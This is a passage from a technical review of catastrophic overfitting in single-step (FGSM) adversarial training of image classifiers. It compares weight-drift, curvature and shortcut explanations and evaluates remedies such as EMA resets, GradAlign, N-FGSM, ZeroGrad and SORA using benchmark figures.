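The explanations so far attribute the collapse to the loss surface around each image, easy features in the photographs, or label information in the perturbations. Pan proposed one based on the path of the network's weights during training. On this view, the weights of a collapsing network drift in a direction that destroys robustness but barely changes the training loss, so the network has not found a better solution. The gradient in that direction is too small to stop the drift or reverse it.

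### Two copies of the weights

Pan's main tool is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, a second copy that training never uses. After each batch, the software moves the copy slightly towards the current weights w:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

Averaging the weights cancels much of the jitter between batches and often gives a better network. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. The averaged copy changes slowly because the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it, and the latest epoch about 17%.

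Pan repeated plain FGSM training with the benchmark's settings (a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255), saving the weights and their exponential moving average (EMA) every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before overfitting and the next one, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while the EMA stayed robust.

| Measurement | Weights before | Weights 100 batches later | EMA throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
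| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

The EMA's survival over 100 batches is weak evidence by itself, because so little of the average had changed by then. The benchmark's training logs are more informative. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and not at all in the other seven. If the weights stay collapsed for 24 epochs, 99% of the EMA comes from collapsed weights, so the EMA's slow updating alone is unlikely to explain why it survived in all seven. On CIFAR-100, though, the EMA eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

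Checkpoints every 50 batches also showed that FGSM starts to fail before the network loses robustness. In three seeds, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterward. The curvature view predicts this order, so the drift may be the same increase in curvature, described in terms of the weights.

### The path from the average to the collapsed weights

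To measure how flat the training loss is, Pan drew a straight line from the EMA to the current weights:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w})$$

The network has the averaged weights at α = 0, the current weights at α = 1, and a mixture in between. Pan interpolated this way between 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM perturbations at every point. The training loss varied by no more than ±7.5% along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end than at the start. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, which would take PGD-10 accuracy from 45% to between 10% and 14%. The robustness curve bends sharply 60% to 80% of the way along the path.

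Pan calls a direction blind if the training loss L hardly changes along it while the robustness R changes a great deal:

$$|L(w+\alpha v) - L(w)| \le c\,\alpha, \qquad |R(w+\alpha v) - R(w)| \ge C\,\alpha, \qquad C \gg c$$

Pan estimated that robustness was about ten times as sensitive as the training loss along the measured direction. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had earlier reported a similar mismatch, in which paths between ordinarily trained networks kept standard accuracy high but crossed a barrier in the robustness loss. Pan's result is more surprising because the flat loss is the adversarial training loss itself.

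Pan also followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse, attacking each from the same random start. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In the healthy network, these images had a median margin (the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score) of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The collapse is therefore less abrupt than it appears from the average, but this doesn't favour drift over the other explanations, since any weakening of the network would probably affect the images nearest a decision boundary first.

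### Does the collapse lower the training loss?

Shortcut accounts imply that the training loss falls when the network overfits to FGSM, because a network that has returned to easy features, or that predicts the label from the perturbation, should fit its perturbed training images better than before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a jump in FGSM accuracy on test images from 43.5% to 86.7%, which also suggests that the training loss falls.

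Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) plotted the training loss in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 three times each with random-start FGSM, GradAlign and FGSM-MEP, and all three methods collapsed. At the collapse, the loss on perturbed training images dropped sharply, while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. Some runs later recovered without intervention, and both losses then rose quickly. In these runs, the training loss was higher when the network was robust, both before the collapse and after the recovery.

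*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* reports similar evidence at 8/255. Early in random-start FGSM training, most perturbed images had losses between 1 and 3.5. The number with losses below 0.5 then grew gradually until the collapse. FGSM-MEP, which didn't collapse at this budget, kept most losses between 1.5 and 3.0. Discarding every perturbed image with a loss below 1 raised final robust accuracy from 1.23% to 44.49%. But discarding only the 500 or so images with losses above 4.5 gave 43.71%, so the low-loss images may not cause the collapse.

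Pan's loss is hard to compare with these because of label smoothing, which asks the network for less than full certainty. With a smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the usual formula sets the target at 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the others. The lowest possible loss is then

$$-0.64 \log 0.64 - 9 \times 0.04 \log 0.04 \approx 1.44$$

and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. However easy the images became, none of Pan's could ever have a loss below 0.5. The smoothing also makes a change of 7.5% larger than it sounds. Around a loss of 1.9, for example, the band runs from 1.76 to 2.04, which is a third of the distance between an even guess and a perfect fit.

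The FGSM accuracy is also hard to reconcile with a flat loss. If a network gives its top class the same probability on every image and divides the rest equally, its lowest possible smoothed loss is about 2.13 at 45% accuracy and 1.66 at 86%, a fall of 22%. A full jump in FGSM accuracy on the training images should therefore be visible even in Pan's loss. However, the collapsed ends of the paths still had some robustness, so they may have come before the full jump.

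The starting point matters too. Pan's lines start from the EMA, while Zhao and colleagues followed the current weights from epoch to epoch. The EMA may well have a lower loss than the current weights, which move around a lot while the learning rate is high. If so, the collapsed weights could have a lower loss than the weights of 100 batches earlier, but not a lower loss than the EMA.

The two sets of results are compatible if the loss stays roughly level while robustness disappears, then falls over the following epochs as the network fits perturbations that no longer work as attacks. Pan would then be right about how the network reaches the collapsed state, and the shortcut accounts could explain why it stays there. The gradual growth in low-loss images before the collapse is evidence against this. Measuring the loss of the current weights on a fixed set of training images every 25 batches,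 in runs with and without label smoothing, would show whether the loss falls before or after robustness disappears.

### Why the weights would drift

Pan explains the drift with three propositions, which are informal arguments and not full proofs.

1. The average weight update along a direction v is −η⟨∇L, v⟩, where η is the learning rate. If the training loss is flat along v, this is close to zero, so only the random noise of batch training moves the weights in that direction.
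2. If the noise has no preferred direction, the squared distance that the weights drift grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the squared drift of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/T.
3. Replacing the weights with their average therefore keeps what training has learned, discards the drift and barely changes the training loss.

The statement about averages is wrong as written. A squared distance that grows in proportion to T describes a random walk, and the average position of a random walk also moves away from the start, with about a third of the walk's squared distance. The 1/T rate applies to the average step, not the average position. An EMA gives old positions less and less weight, so it would follow the walk with a delay of roughly 2,000 batches. Noise alone would therefore make the EMA collapse late, as it did on CIFAR-100, but doesn't explain why the EMA didn't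 collapse in seven of the CIFAR-10 runs.

Pan also sketches how a blind direction could arise in the last layer. A change that widens the margins without altering any prediction leaves clean accuracy the same. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so training hardly resists the change, and attacks with few steps stall. But Pan trained with the smoothed loss, which the sketch doesn't describe. If the nine wrong classes have equal scores, that loss is lowest at a margin of log 16, about 2.8, and rises beyond that. Pan doesn't claim that the sketch proves such directions exist in full-size networks.

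### Resetting the weights to their average

If training can't undo the drift and the average has mostly avoided it, the obvious remedy is to copy the average back into the network. Pan's guard measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their EMA when accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets. Pan chose 8 points because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs and always dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of a collapse.

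Pan added the guard to a stronger single-step method than plain FGSM training, one that trains on clean images with smoothed labels and adds two penalties on the difference between the class scores for the clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, all four seeds stayed robust with the guard, while two of the four collapsed without it and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Variant of the remedy | AutoAttack accuracy |
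|---|---|
| Guard with an 8-point threshold, four seeds | 50.45% on average |
| Guard with a 10-point threshold, on a seed that needed it | 7.94% |
| Reset at epoch 18, with no detector | 49.99% |
| Weak continuous pull towards the EMA, five seeds | 50.1% to 50.5% in four, 7.14% in one |
| Stronger continuous pull | 8.15% |
| Fallback to the penalised loss, with no reset | 7.05% |

The reset at a fixed epoch shows that the averaged weights, not the detector, rescue the network, although choosing the epoch required knowing when that seed would collapse. The 10-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later than the 8-point threshold, which was too late because the EMA had already averaged in too much of the collapsed weights.

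The evidence for the guard is limited. It reset the weights in only one of the four main CIFAR-10 runs. It never did so in the main runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the robustness there came from the underlying method. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

A more serious problem is that the guard doesn't fix plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift. With the guard, plain FGSM training reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what the benchmark gets by keeping the best averaged checkpoint. With no limit on resets, the guard reset training 68 times in 100 epochs. The EMA kept its robustness through the first collapse, but training from it triggered the guard again.

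Pan's explanation is that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually moves the average too. But such a bias is a steady push in one direction, and according to the first proposition, almost no such push exists. The flat paths and the propositions therefore come from different situations. In plain FGSM training, something seems to push the weights towards collapse, as the shortcut accounts predict. The push could be weak enough to fit within Pan's ±7.5%, since following a slight slope for thousands of batches can move the weights far.

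Changing the attack works better here than changing the weights. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* briefly switches to PGD, which lets plain FGSM training recover from each collapse. These switches give the training loss a slope back towards robustness.

### Other explanations based on optimisation

Pulling weights towards an average is an older idea than Pan's study. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 paper added a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the average of earlier ones. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, the average accuracy of the best checkpoints under AutoAttack rose from 14.84% to 17.14%. As in Pan's experiments, the strength of the penalty mattered. Training collapsed without it, and doubling its chosen weight of 0.1 reduced accuracy. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also uses weight averaging, along with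 a penalty on sensitivity to the input, but it attributes the collapse to worsening adversarial examples, as the curvature view does.

*Subspace Adversarial Training* has stronger evidence that the weights' path matters. In one experiment, the per-image gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, measured on a fixed batch, had an almost constant average size until the collapse, then jumped. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before the collapse delayed it but did not prevent it. The paper's remedy collects weights from early in training, before the collapse, and finds the 80 main directions in which they moved. It then restarts training with updates confined to those directions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this prevented the collapse and gave over 51% accuracy under PGD-50.

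This fits the idea that the weights collapse by moving in a direction that healthy training doesn't need. It fits less well with a drift across a flat region of the loss, because large gradients on individual images mean that each image's loss is steep in the weights, even if the slopes partly cancel across a batch. Pan's propositions are consistent with the large gradients if these supply more noise, but the gradients jumped at the same time as the collapse, so the jump may be a consequence of it.

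*ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the collapse to sudden, large weight updates. When an input gradient value is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip the perturbation at that pixel from +ε to −ε. According to the paper, such values can cause large updates even near a local minimum of the FGSM loss. It suggests limiting the size of weight updates or setting tiny input gradients to zero before computing the perturbation.

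Other researchers start from the two levels of the min-max objective. The solution at each level depends on the other, but adversarial training usually just alternates between them. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) shows that FGSM training amounts to solving a linearised version of the inner problem. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on combining this alternation with a single large attack step. Once the attack fails, the weights adapt to useless perturbations, which makes the next perturbations useless too.

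FGSM-PCO, a method from Wang and colleagues, mixes each image's perturbed version from the previous epoch with a new one. The share of the old version equals the probability that the network assigns to the true class on the new FGSM image. If FGSM images suddenly become easy to classify, this probability approaches 1 and training relies mostly on the older perturbations. To test whether this could reverse a collapse, they let plain FGSM training fail on CIFAR-10 at epoch 16 and FGSM-MEP fail on Tiny-ImageNet at epoch 50, then switched to FGSM-PCO. The switch restored robustness both times, without a return to earlier weights. Gradient training can therefore recover robustness from collapsed weights if the perturbations change.

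## What the methods that prevent it reveal about the cause

Switching to FGSM-PCO was both a repair and a test of what had gone wrong. Most methods for preventing catastrophic overfitting can also serve as experiments, even when researchers present them as finished tools. The researchers name a cause, alter it and report that the collapse no longer happens. How strongly this supports the named cause depends on what else the method altered and whether it would still have worked if the explanation were wrong.

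### Penalising a bent loss surface

GradAlign is the most direct test of the curvature view, because its penalty is the suspected cause itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the FGSM training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls:

$$L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y) + \lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The shift η is random within the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering the penalty requires computing how two input gradients change with each network weight, so the software has to differentiate through a gradient computation. This makes training take about three times as long as FGSM training.

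In five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training with the GradAlign penalty averaged 47.58% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 0.02% without it. The penalty had little effect where there was no collapse to prevent. On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM training reached 41.4% with it and 42.1% without it. Two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 47.76% with it and 48.43% without it. At 16/255, where two-step PGD training often collapses, the penalty raised the average from 9.92% to 29.80%. This pattern suggests that GradAlign helps mainly by preventing the collapse, not by improving training in general.

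It's less clear that gradient alignment is what prevents the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with two older penalties. One shrinks the gradient and ignores its direction, and the other, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM version. Both penalties and GradAlign prevented the collapse at 8/255, with accuracies between 46.69% and 47.58%. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 28.88% and CURE 25.38%, while the gradient-size penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Direction therefore seems to matter at large budgets, while almost any smoothing of the loss seems to be enough at the standard budget of 8/255.

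ELLE tests the same view without comparing gradients. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box and a third point $x_c$ between them, at a random fraction α of the way from $x_a$ to $x_b$. It then penalises the squared gap between the loss at $x_c$ and the straight-line prediction:

$$\big(L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big)^2$$

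If the losses at the ends are 0.5 and 0.7, the prediction halfway is 0.6, and an actual loss of 1.0 gives a penalty of 0.16. The penalty needs three extra forward passes and no differentiation through gradients.

If curvature is the cause, ELLE should work about as well as GradAlign, but one of its three benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 probably collapsed. The penalty could have been too weak, or the problem could be where ELLE measures the loss. ELLE and GradAlign both sample random points, and Teymourian and colleagues cite earlier findings that the loss curves most in adversarial directions. The loss can look straight between random points and still bend along the direction that FGSM uses.

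### Does GradAlign work at large budgets?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with GradAlign at 24/255 and 32/255 and saw no collapse. In a 2026 comparison at 16/255 by Zhao and colleagues, GradAlign ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10 in all three runs. Accuracy under FGSM was 69.51%, so the networks had overfit to FGSM.

The result at 32/255 is weak evidence because those networks had almost no robustness to lose. Their accuracy was 23.07% on clean images and 12.93% under PGD, and guessing gives 10%. The networks trained at 24/255 are better evidence, with 41.80% on clean images and 17.07% under PGD.

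The strength of the penalty most likely explains the conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. When they varied λ at 16/255, values from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% accuracy under PGD, while some or all runs collapsed at small values. Anyone who kept λ = 0.2 at 16/255 would be just below the range that works. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues give no λ beside their result, and differences in the training schedule could also matter. A one-off mistake is less likely, since GradAlign had also collapsed at 16/255 in their 2023 paper.

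If λ is the reason, the two results are consistent, and the dependence on λ mildly supports the curvature view, because a larger λ gives more protection. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ by its results on the test images, and keeping only the successful settings tends to make a method look reliable.

A collapse with high gradient alignment would be much stronger evidence against the curvature view. Measuring alignment in the three failed networks would show whether the penalty was too weak to keep the gradients parallel or robustness disappeared even though they stayed parallel.

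### N-FGSM and the length of the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argued that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and that randomness isn't important in itself. N-FGSM is a good test of this because it makes perturbations longer. de Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. They shift the image by random noise of up to twice the budget, take a full FGSM step from there, and don't clip the result:

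$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim U([-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]^d)$$

At a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM can change a single input value by up to 24/255. If the noise and the gradient's sign are roughly independent, the typical change is about 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and 7.1/255 for FGSM with a clipped random start. N-FGSM didn't collapse at any budget that de Jorge and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, though it should have failed first if long perturbations caused the collapse. It also matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the training time.

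N-FGSM's step from the noisy point, where it computes its gradient, is exactly as long as plain FGSM's step from the clean image. Measuring from the noisy point therefore also gives N-FGSM no advantage in length that could support the length explanation.

The noise and the clipping were also tested separately. Without clipping, noise of up to ε still allowed collapses at larger budgets, while noise of up to 2ε prevented them. Clipping lowered robustness at 8/255, and lowered it further as the noise grew. Clipping a very noisy perturbation removes much of the gradient step and leaves mostly noise, because both must fit within the same budget.

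Cutting the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 did help, so step size matters when nothing else changes, but randomness has a separate effect.

The success of N-FGSM, which trains with strong noise, fits several explanations of the overfitting. De Jorge and colleagues found that networks trained this way kept a loss surface as smooth as GradAlign's, and they cite theory that links training on noisy inputs to a penalty on steep functions. This would mean that N-FGSM, like GradAlign, works by reducing curvature. But strong noise could also mask information about the label in the perturbation, or make faint patterns in the photographs less useful.

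### ZeroGrad, with several explanations

When the gradient for an input value is close to zero, ZeroGrad leaves that value at its random starting point. It perturbs the other values as usual. The method is meant to prevent the large weight updates that its designers attribute to these near-zero gradients.

Teymourian and colleagues use curvature to explain why the same method, ZeroGrad, works. When FGSM changes an input value by ε, the loss changes by about ε times the size of that value's gradient, plus a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the gradient is tiny, the curvature term can outweigh the gradient term, so the change may lower the loss. ZeroGrad skips those values, which keeps the perturbation harmful. Their derivation is loose, because it pairs each pixel's gradient with a curvature direction that generally mixes many pixels, but the basic argument is plausible.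 ZeroGrad also shortens the perturbation, which is a third possible reason for its success.

In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, ZeroGrad consistently avoided the collapse with its settings tuned for each dataset and budget, but it was less robust than N-FGSM and GradAlign, especially at large budgets. In Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, ZeroGrad stayed stable in all three seeds, while GradAlign collapsed in all three.

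### Fine-tuning and pretrained weights

The one-epoch repair on clean images, which Zhao and colleagues borrowed from backdoor defence, also works when the network loses part of what it has learned. In one version, they replaced the first layers of a collapsed network with fresh random weights, froze them and trained the remaining layers on clean images for an epoch. All three random-start runs became robust, with an average accuracy of 21.87% under PGD-50, compared with 21.75% when they fine-tuned every weight. With FGSM-MEP, freezing random layers stabilised only one run in three.

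Replacing several layers changes everything that depends on them, including the loss surface and the FGSM perturbations, so the success of this repair doesn't show that a hidden trigger is the cause.

Starting from pretrained weights doesn't always prevent the collapse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet from pretrained weights, and it still collapsed at 4/255. Pretraining gives a network useful features before adversarial training begins, so the collapse doesn't require a lack of them. But without a matching run from random weights, we can't tell whether pretraining delayed or hastened the collapse.

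Zhao and colleagues penalise outlying weights, which they suspect carry the trigger. The penalty is tiny until a weight's distance from the layer's average size reaches about ten times that average, and then it grows exponentially. It prevented the collapse in all three random-start runs at 16/255, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. But a few very large weights could also make a layer oversensitive to noise, as the Laplace-like filter did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network, so restraining them should also help if the curvature view is right.

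### Twenty methods under the same rules

Most papers test their own remedy with their own training recipe. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and label smoothing. They trained each method for 100 epochs with three seeds and no extra data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, had the highest accuracy of the fast methods.

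| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM and GradAlign perform about equally well, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds and PGD training took 28,575, so GradAlign no longer saved time.

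The comparison with PGD depends on weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they used it for every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. N-FGSM is three points above PGD without averaging and almost three points below PGD with it. The leading fast method also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT had 14.41%, below plain FGSM's 16.62%.

These scores don't show whether a method prevents catastrophic overfitting, because they come from each run's best validation checkpoint and hide any later collapse. Zhao and colleagues report both the best checkpoint and the final network, and the ranking changes a great deal. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255:

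| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 18.43% | 18.06% |
| GradAlign | 17.02% | 0.00% |
| Random start with outlier penalty | 15.72% | 15.70% |
| Random start | 12.63% | 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 12.07% | 10.87% |

When the methods are ranked by their best checkpoints, GradAlign is second and ZeroGrad is last, but GradAlign collapsed in every run and ZeroGrad in none. Best-checkpoint scores are useful to someone who wants a robust network and is willing to stop training early. The final network and the training curve are better evidence about the cause.

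### SORA and the quadratic bound

On CIFAR-10, the best fast methods are within half a point of averaged PGD training with less than half the computation. Recent work has turned to methods that don't need tuning for each dataset and to changes in the loss that improve existing methods.

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented in 2026, adapts the attack's step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the input gradient before the step, p its signs and g′ the gradient after it. The software already computes both during training. The step size is

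$$\alpha^* = \min\!\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}}\right)$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient values. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, the fraction is 1, and SORA uses the maximum step of 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the maximum is 16/255. A fraction of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, and a fraction of 0 gives about 5/255. SORA keeps a running average of the fraction over past batches, and then draws a random step between 0 and α* for each input value.

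Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings for every dataset and network. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal examples. When Teymourian's group searched for better settings for the older methods, they found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. Strong noise therefore does not always prevent collapse, although N-FGSM prevented every collapse in its original tests.

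The SORA paper proposes that N-FGSM succeeds because varied perturbations stop the network from overfitting to one perturbation size. Its experiments on PathMNIST only partly support this. Removing the random draw of step sizes lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptation to curvature lowered it to 17.23%. SORA's random start still provided some variety in both cases, but the adaptation clearly mattered more. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step in almost every batch, so shrinking the step can't be what prevented the collapse there.

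The quadratic bound changes the loss and leaves the attack alone. In You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, z and z′ are the class scores for the clean and perturbed image, p is now the vector of clean probabilities, and $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The new training loss is

$$L(z) + (z'-z)\cdot(p-e_y) + \tfrac14\lVert z'-z\rVert^2$$

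Because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is limited, the loss on a perturbed image has an upper bound that combines the clean loss with a penalty for how the perturbation changes the scores. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training on this bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD training. For FGSM with a random start, it lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%.

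You and Lee attribute the drop to poor perturbations, which cause the new loss to smooth the wrong regions. The bound can't make up for a failed attack. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.61 on the clean image and 0.82 after FGSM, as in the invented example of a bent loss surface. The ordinary loss on the perturbed image is 0.20. If the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the bound is 0.22. When a perturbation helps the network, the new loss is therefore almost as low as the old one. You and Lee also kept only the best checkpoints, so their scores can't show whether the bound prevents a later collapse.

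### Can a remedy identify the cause?

Researchers have prevented the collapse by penalising curvature, filtering fine detail out of the images, removing label information, breaking up suspected triggers, resetting the weights to their average, and perturbing the weights layer by layer. Each method works in at least one setting, but the explanations for why they work differ.

If the collapse is a loop of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, in which a failed attack and the weights trained on it keep each other going, then any method that keeps FGSM effective breaks the loop, whatever started it. The method's success therefore doesn't show what triggered the collapse. At most, it shows that whatever the method removed was necessary for the collapse in that setting, and usually it shows less because the method changed several things at once.

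A method that prevents the collapse is more informative when it also strengthens a proposed cause. N-FGSM lengthens the training perturbations and still works, so it weakened the explanation based on perturbation length more than another successful penalty could have. The label-decoding explanation could be tested the same way. A researcher could add a readable code for the true class to every training perturbation, while using strong noise or a smoothness penalty to keep FGSM effective. If the network learned to read the code and still resisted PGD, reading the label would not be enough to cause the collapse.

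Comparing the explanations directly would require switching off each remedy during training. A researcher could train with GradAlign until well past the point where unprotected runs collapse, then set λ to zero and save the weights every few batches. They would measure gradient alignment, the match rate on random labels, the training loss of the current weights, and accuracy under PGD at each checkpoint, then repeat the experiment with N-FGSM, label-information elimination and the other remedies.

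If alignment always fell first, a rise in curvature would be a step in every collapse, and the other explanations would have to account for that rise. Teymourian and colleagues found a hint of this in one FGSM run, where alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. If the order depended on which remedy the researcher had switched off, collapse could happen in more than one way, and no single explanation would cover every case.

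## Where in the network the overfitting sits

Finding where in the network a collapse starts can help explain why it happens. A ResNet-18 has 18 layers in sequence, and the change that makes FGSM ineffective could start in one of them or develop in all of them together. Researchers have looked for it by disturbing single layers, deleting weights and channels from collapsed networks, and training new classifiers on those networks' internal features.

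### The early layers change first

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* tested one layer at a time in a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. The researchers added small random changes to the weights of layer 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 and recorded how much the loss moved. They did this at peak robustness, during the collapse and after it.

At peak robustness, the loss was not very sensitive to any layer, and least sensitive to the early ones. When robustness began to collapse, the loss became sensitive to the early layers, while its sensitivity to the late layers barely changed. By the end, it was most sensitive to the early layers.

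Before the collapse, the early layers were steadier than the later ones, so their sensitivity afterward can't be due only to their position. Position may still contribute, because a change in the first layer passes through every later layer in any network. The test changes the weights, while an attacker changes the image, but the two are related. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so changing either one alters its output, and later layers respond to that output in the same way. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore a reasonable, if indirect, sign of sensitivity to the image.

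The researchers also computed the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly the filters stretch their input in different directions. These values were fairly uniform before the collapse and much more spread out afterwards, and the largest ones in the early layers nearly tripled. If three consecutive layers each tripled how much they stretched one direction, a perturbation in that direction could come out up to 27 times larger than before. Most networks rescale their activations between layers, which would remove some of this growth.

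### Deleting the large weights

The researchers deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights changed almost nothing. Deleting randomly chosen weights lowered FGSM accuracy from 26% to 6% as the share of deleted weights grew, while PGD accuracy rose slightly. Deleting only the largest 10% of the weights lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%, and deleting more of the large weights raised PGD accuracy further. The same cuts in layers 14 to 17 had much less effect.

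FGSM and PGD accuracy normally rise and fall together, so if removing weights lowers one and raises the other, the removal has probably affected something specific to the overfitting. The large weights in the early layers seem to be part of what makes FGSM harmless. But removing them didn't make the network robust, since PGD accuracy was still only 2.65%, well below the 10% that guessing would give.

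Even before the deletions, this network classified only 26% of FGSM images correctly, which is oddly low. The random-start networks that Zhao and colleagues trained at 16/255 for their 2026 paper ended at 76.62%, though the training recipes or test attacks may have differed. The deletions removed a fairly weak resistance to FGSM, and the result might differ in a network that depends more heavily on such weights.

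### Disturbing the early weights during training

If the overfitting depends on a stable set of large early weights, disturbing those weights in every batch should prevent it. The remedy in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* shifts each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by a distance equal to $\lambda_l$ times the overall size of the weights:

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

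Here l is the layer's position, L is the number of layers and β sets the overall strength. In an 18-layer network, the first layer gets the full β, the second about 35% of it, the fifth about 17% and the seventeenth about 1%. The backward pass that computes the FGSM perturbation also gives the direction of the shift, so training takes only 7% longer.

An older method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), also shifts the weights in the direction that increases the loss, but it undoes the shift after each update, while the new method keeps it. The researchers compared several variants at 16/255, all with random-start FGSM, and measured the networks at the end of training.

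| Change to the weights during training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67% | 0.00% |
| AWP, shift removed after each update | 88.47% | 0.00% |
| AWP, shift left in the weights | 30.00% | 12.53% |
| Layer-wise shift, left in the weights | 64.83% | 15.69% |
| Layer-wise shift in a random direction | 53.87% | 11.22% |

Training collapsed unless the shift was left in the weights. Concentrating the shift in the early layers mainly helped preserve clean accuracy, as expected if the late layers didn't need shifting. However, shifting only the first layer did not prevent the collapse, so if the fault lies in the early layers, it involves more than one of them.

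Random shifts also worked, though less well, so the shifts don't have to follow the direction that increases the loss. The strength β needed retuning for each budget, and with a random start it rose from 0.002 at 8/255 to 0.3 at 32/255. At 32/255, even N-FGSM ended at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the layer-wise shift raised this to 8.85%, compared with 10.88% for PGD-10 training.

### One channel in the first layer

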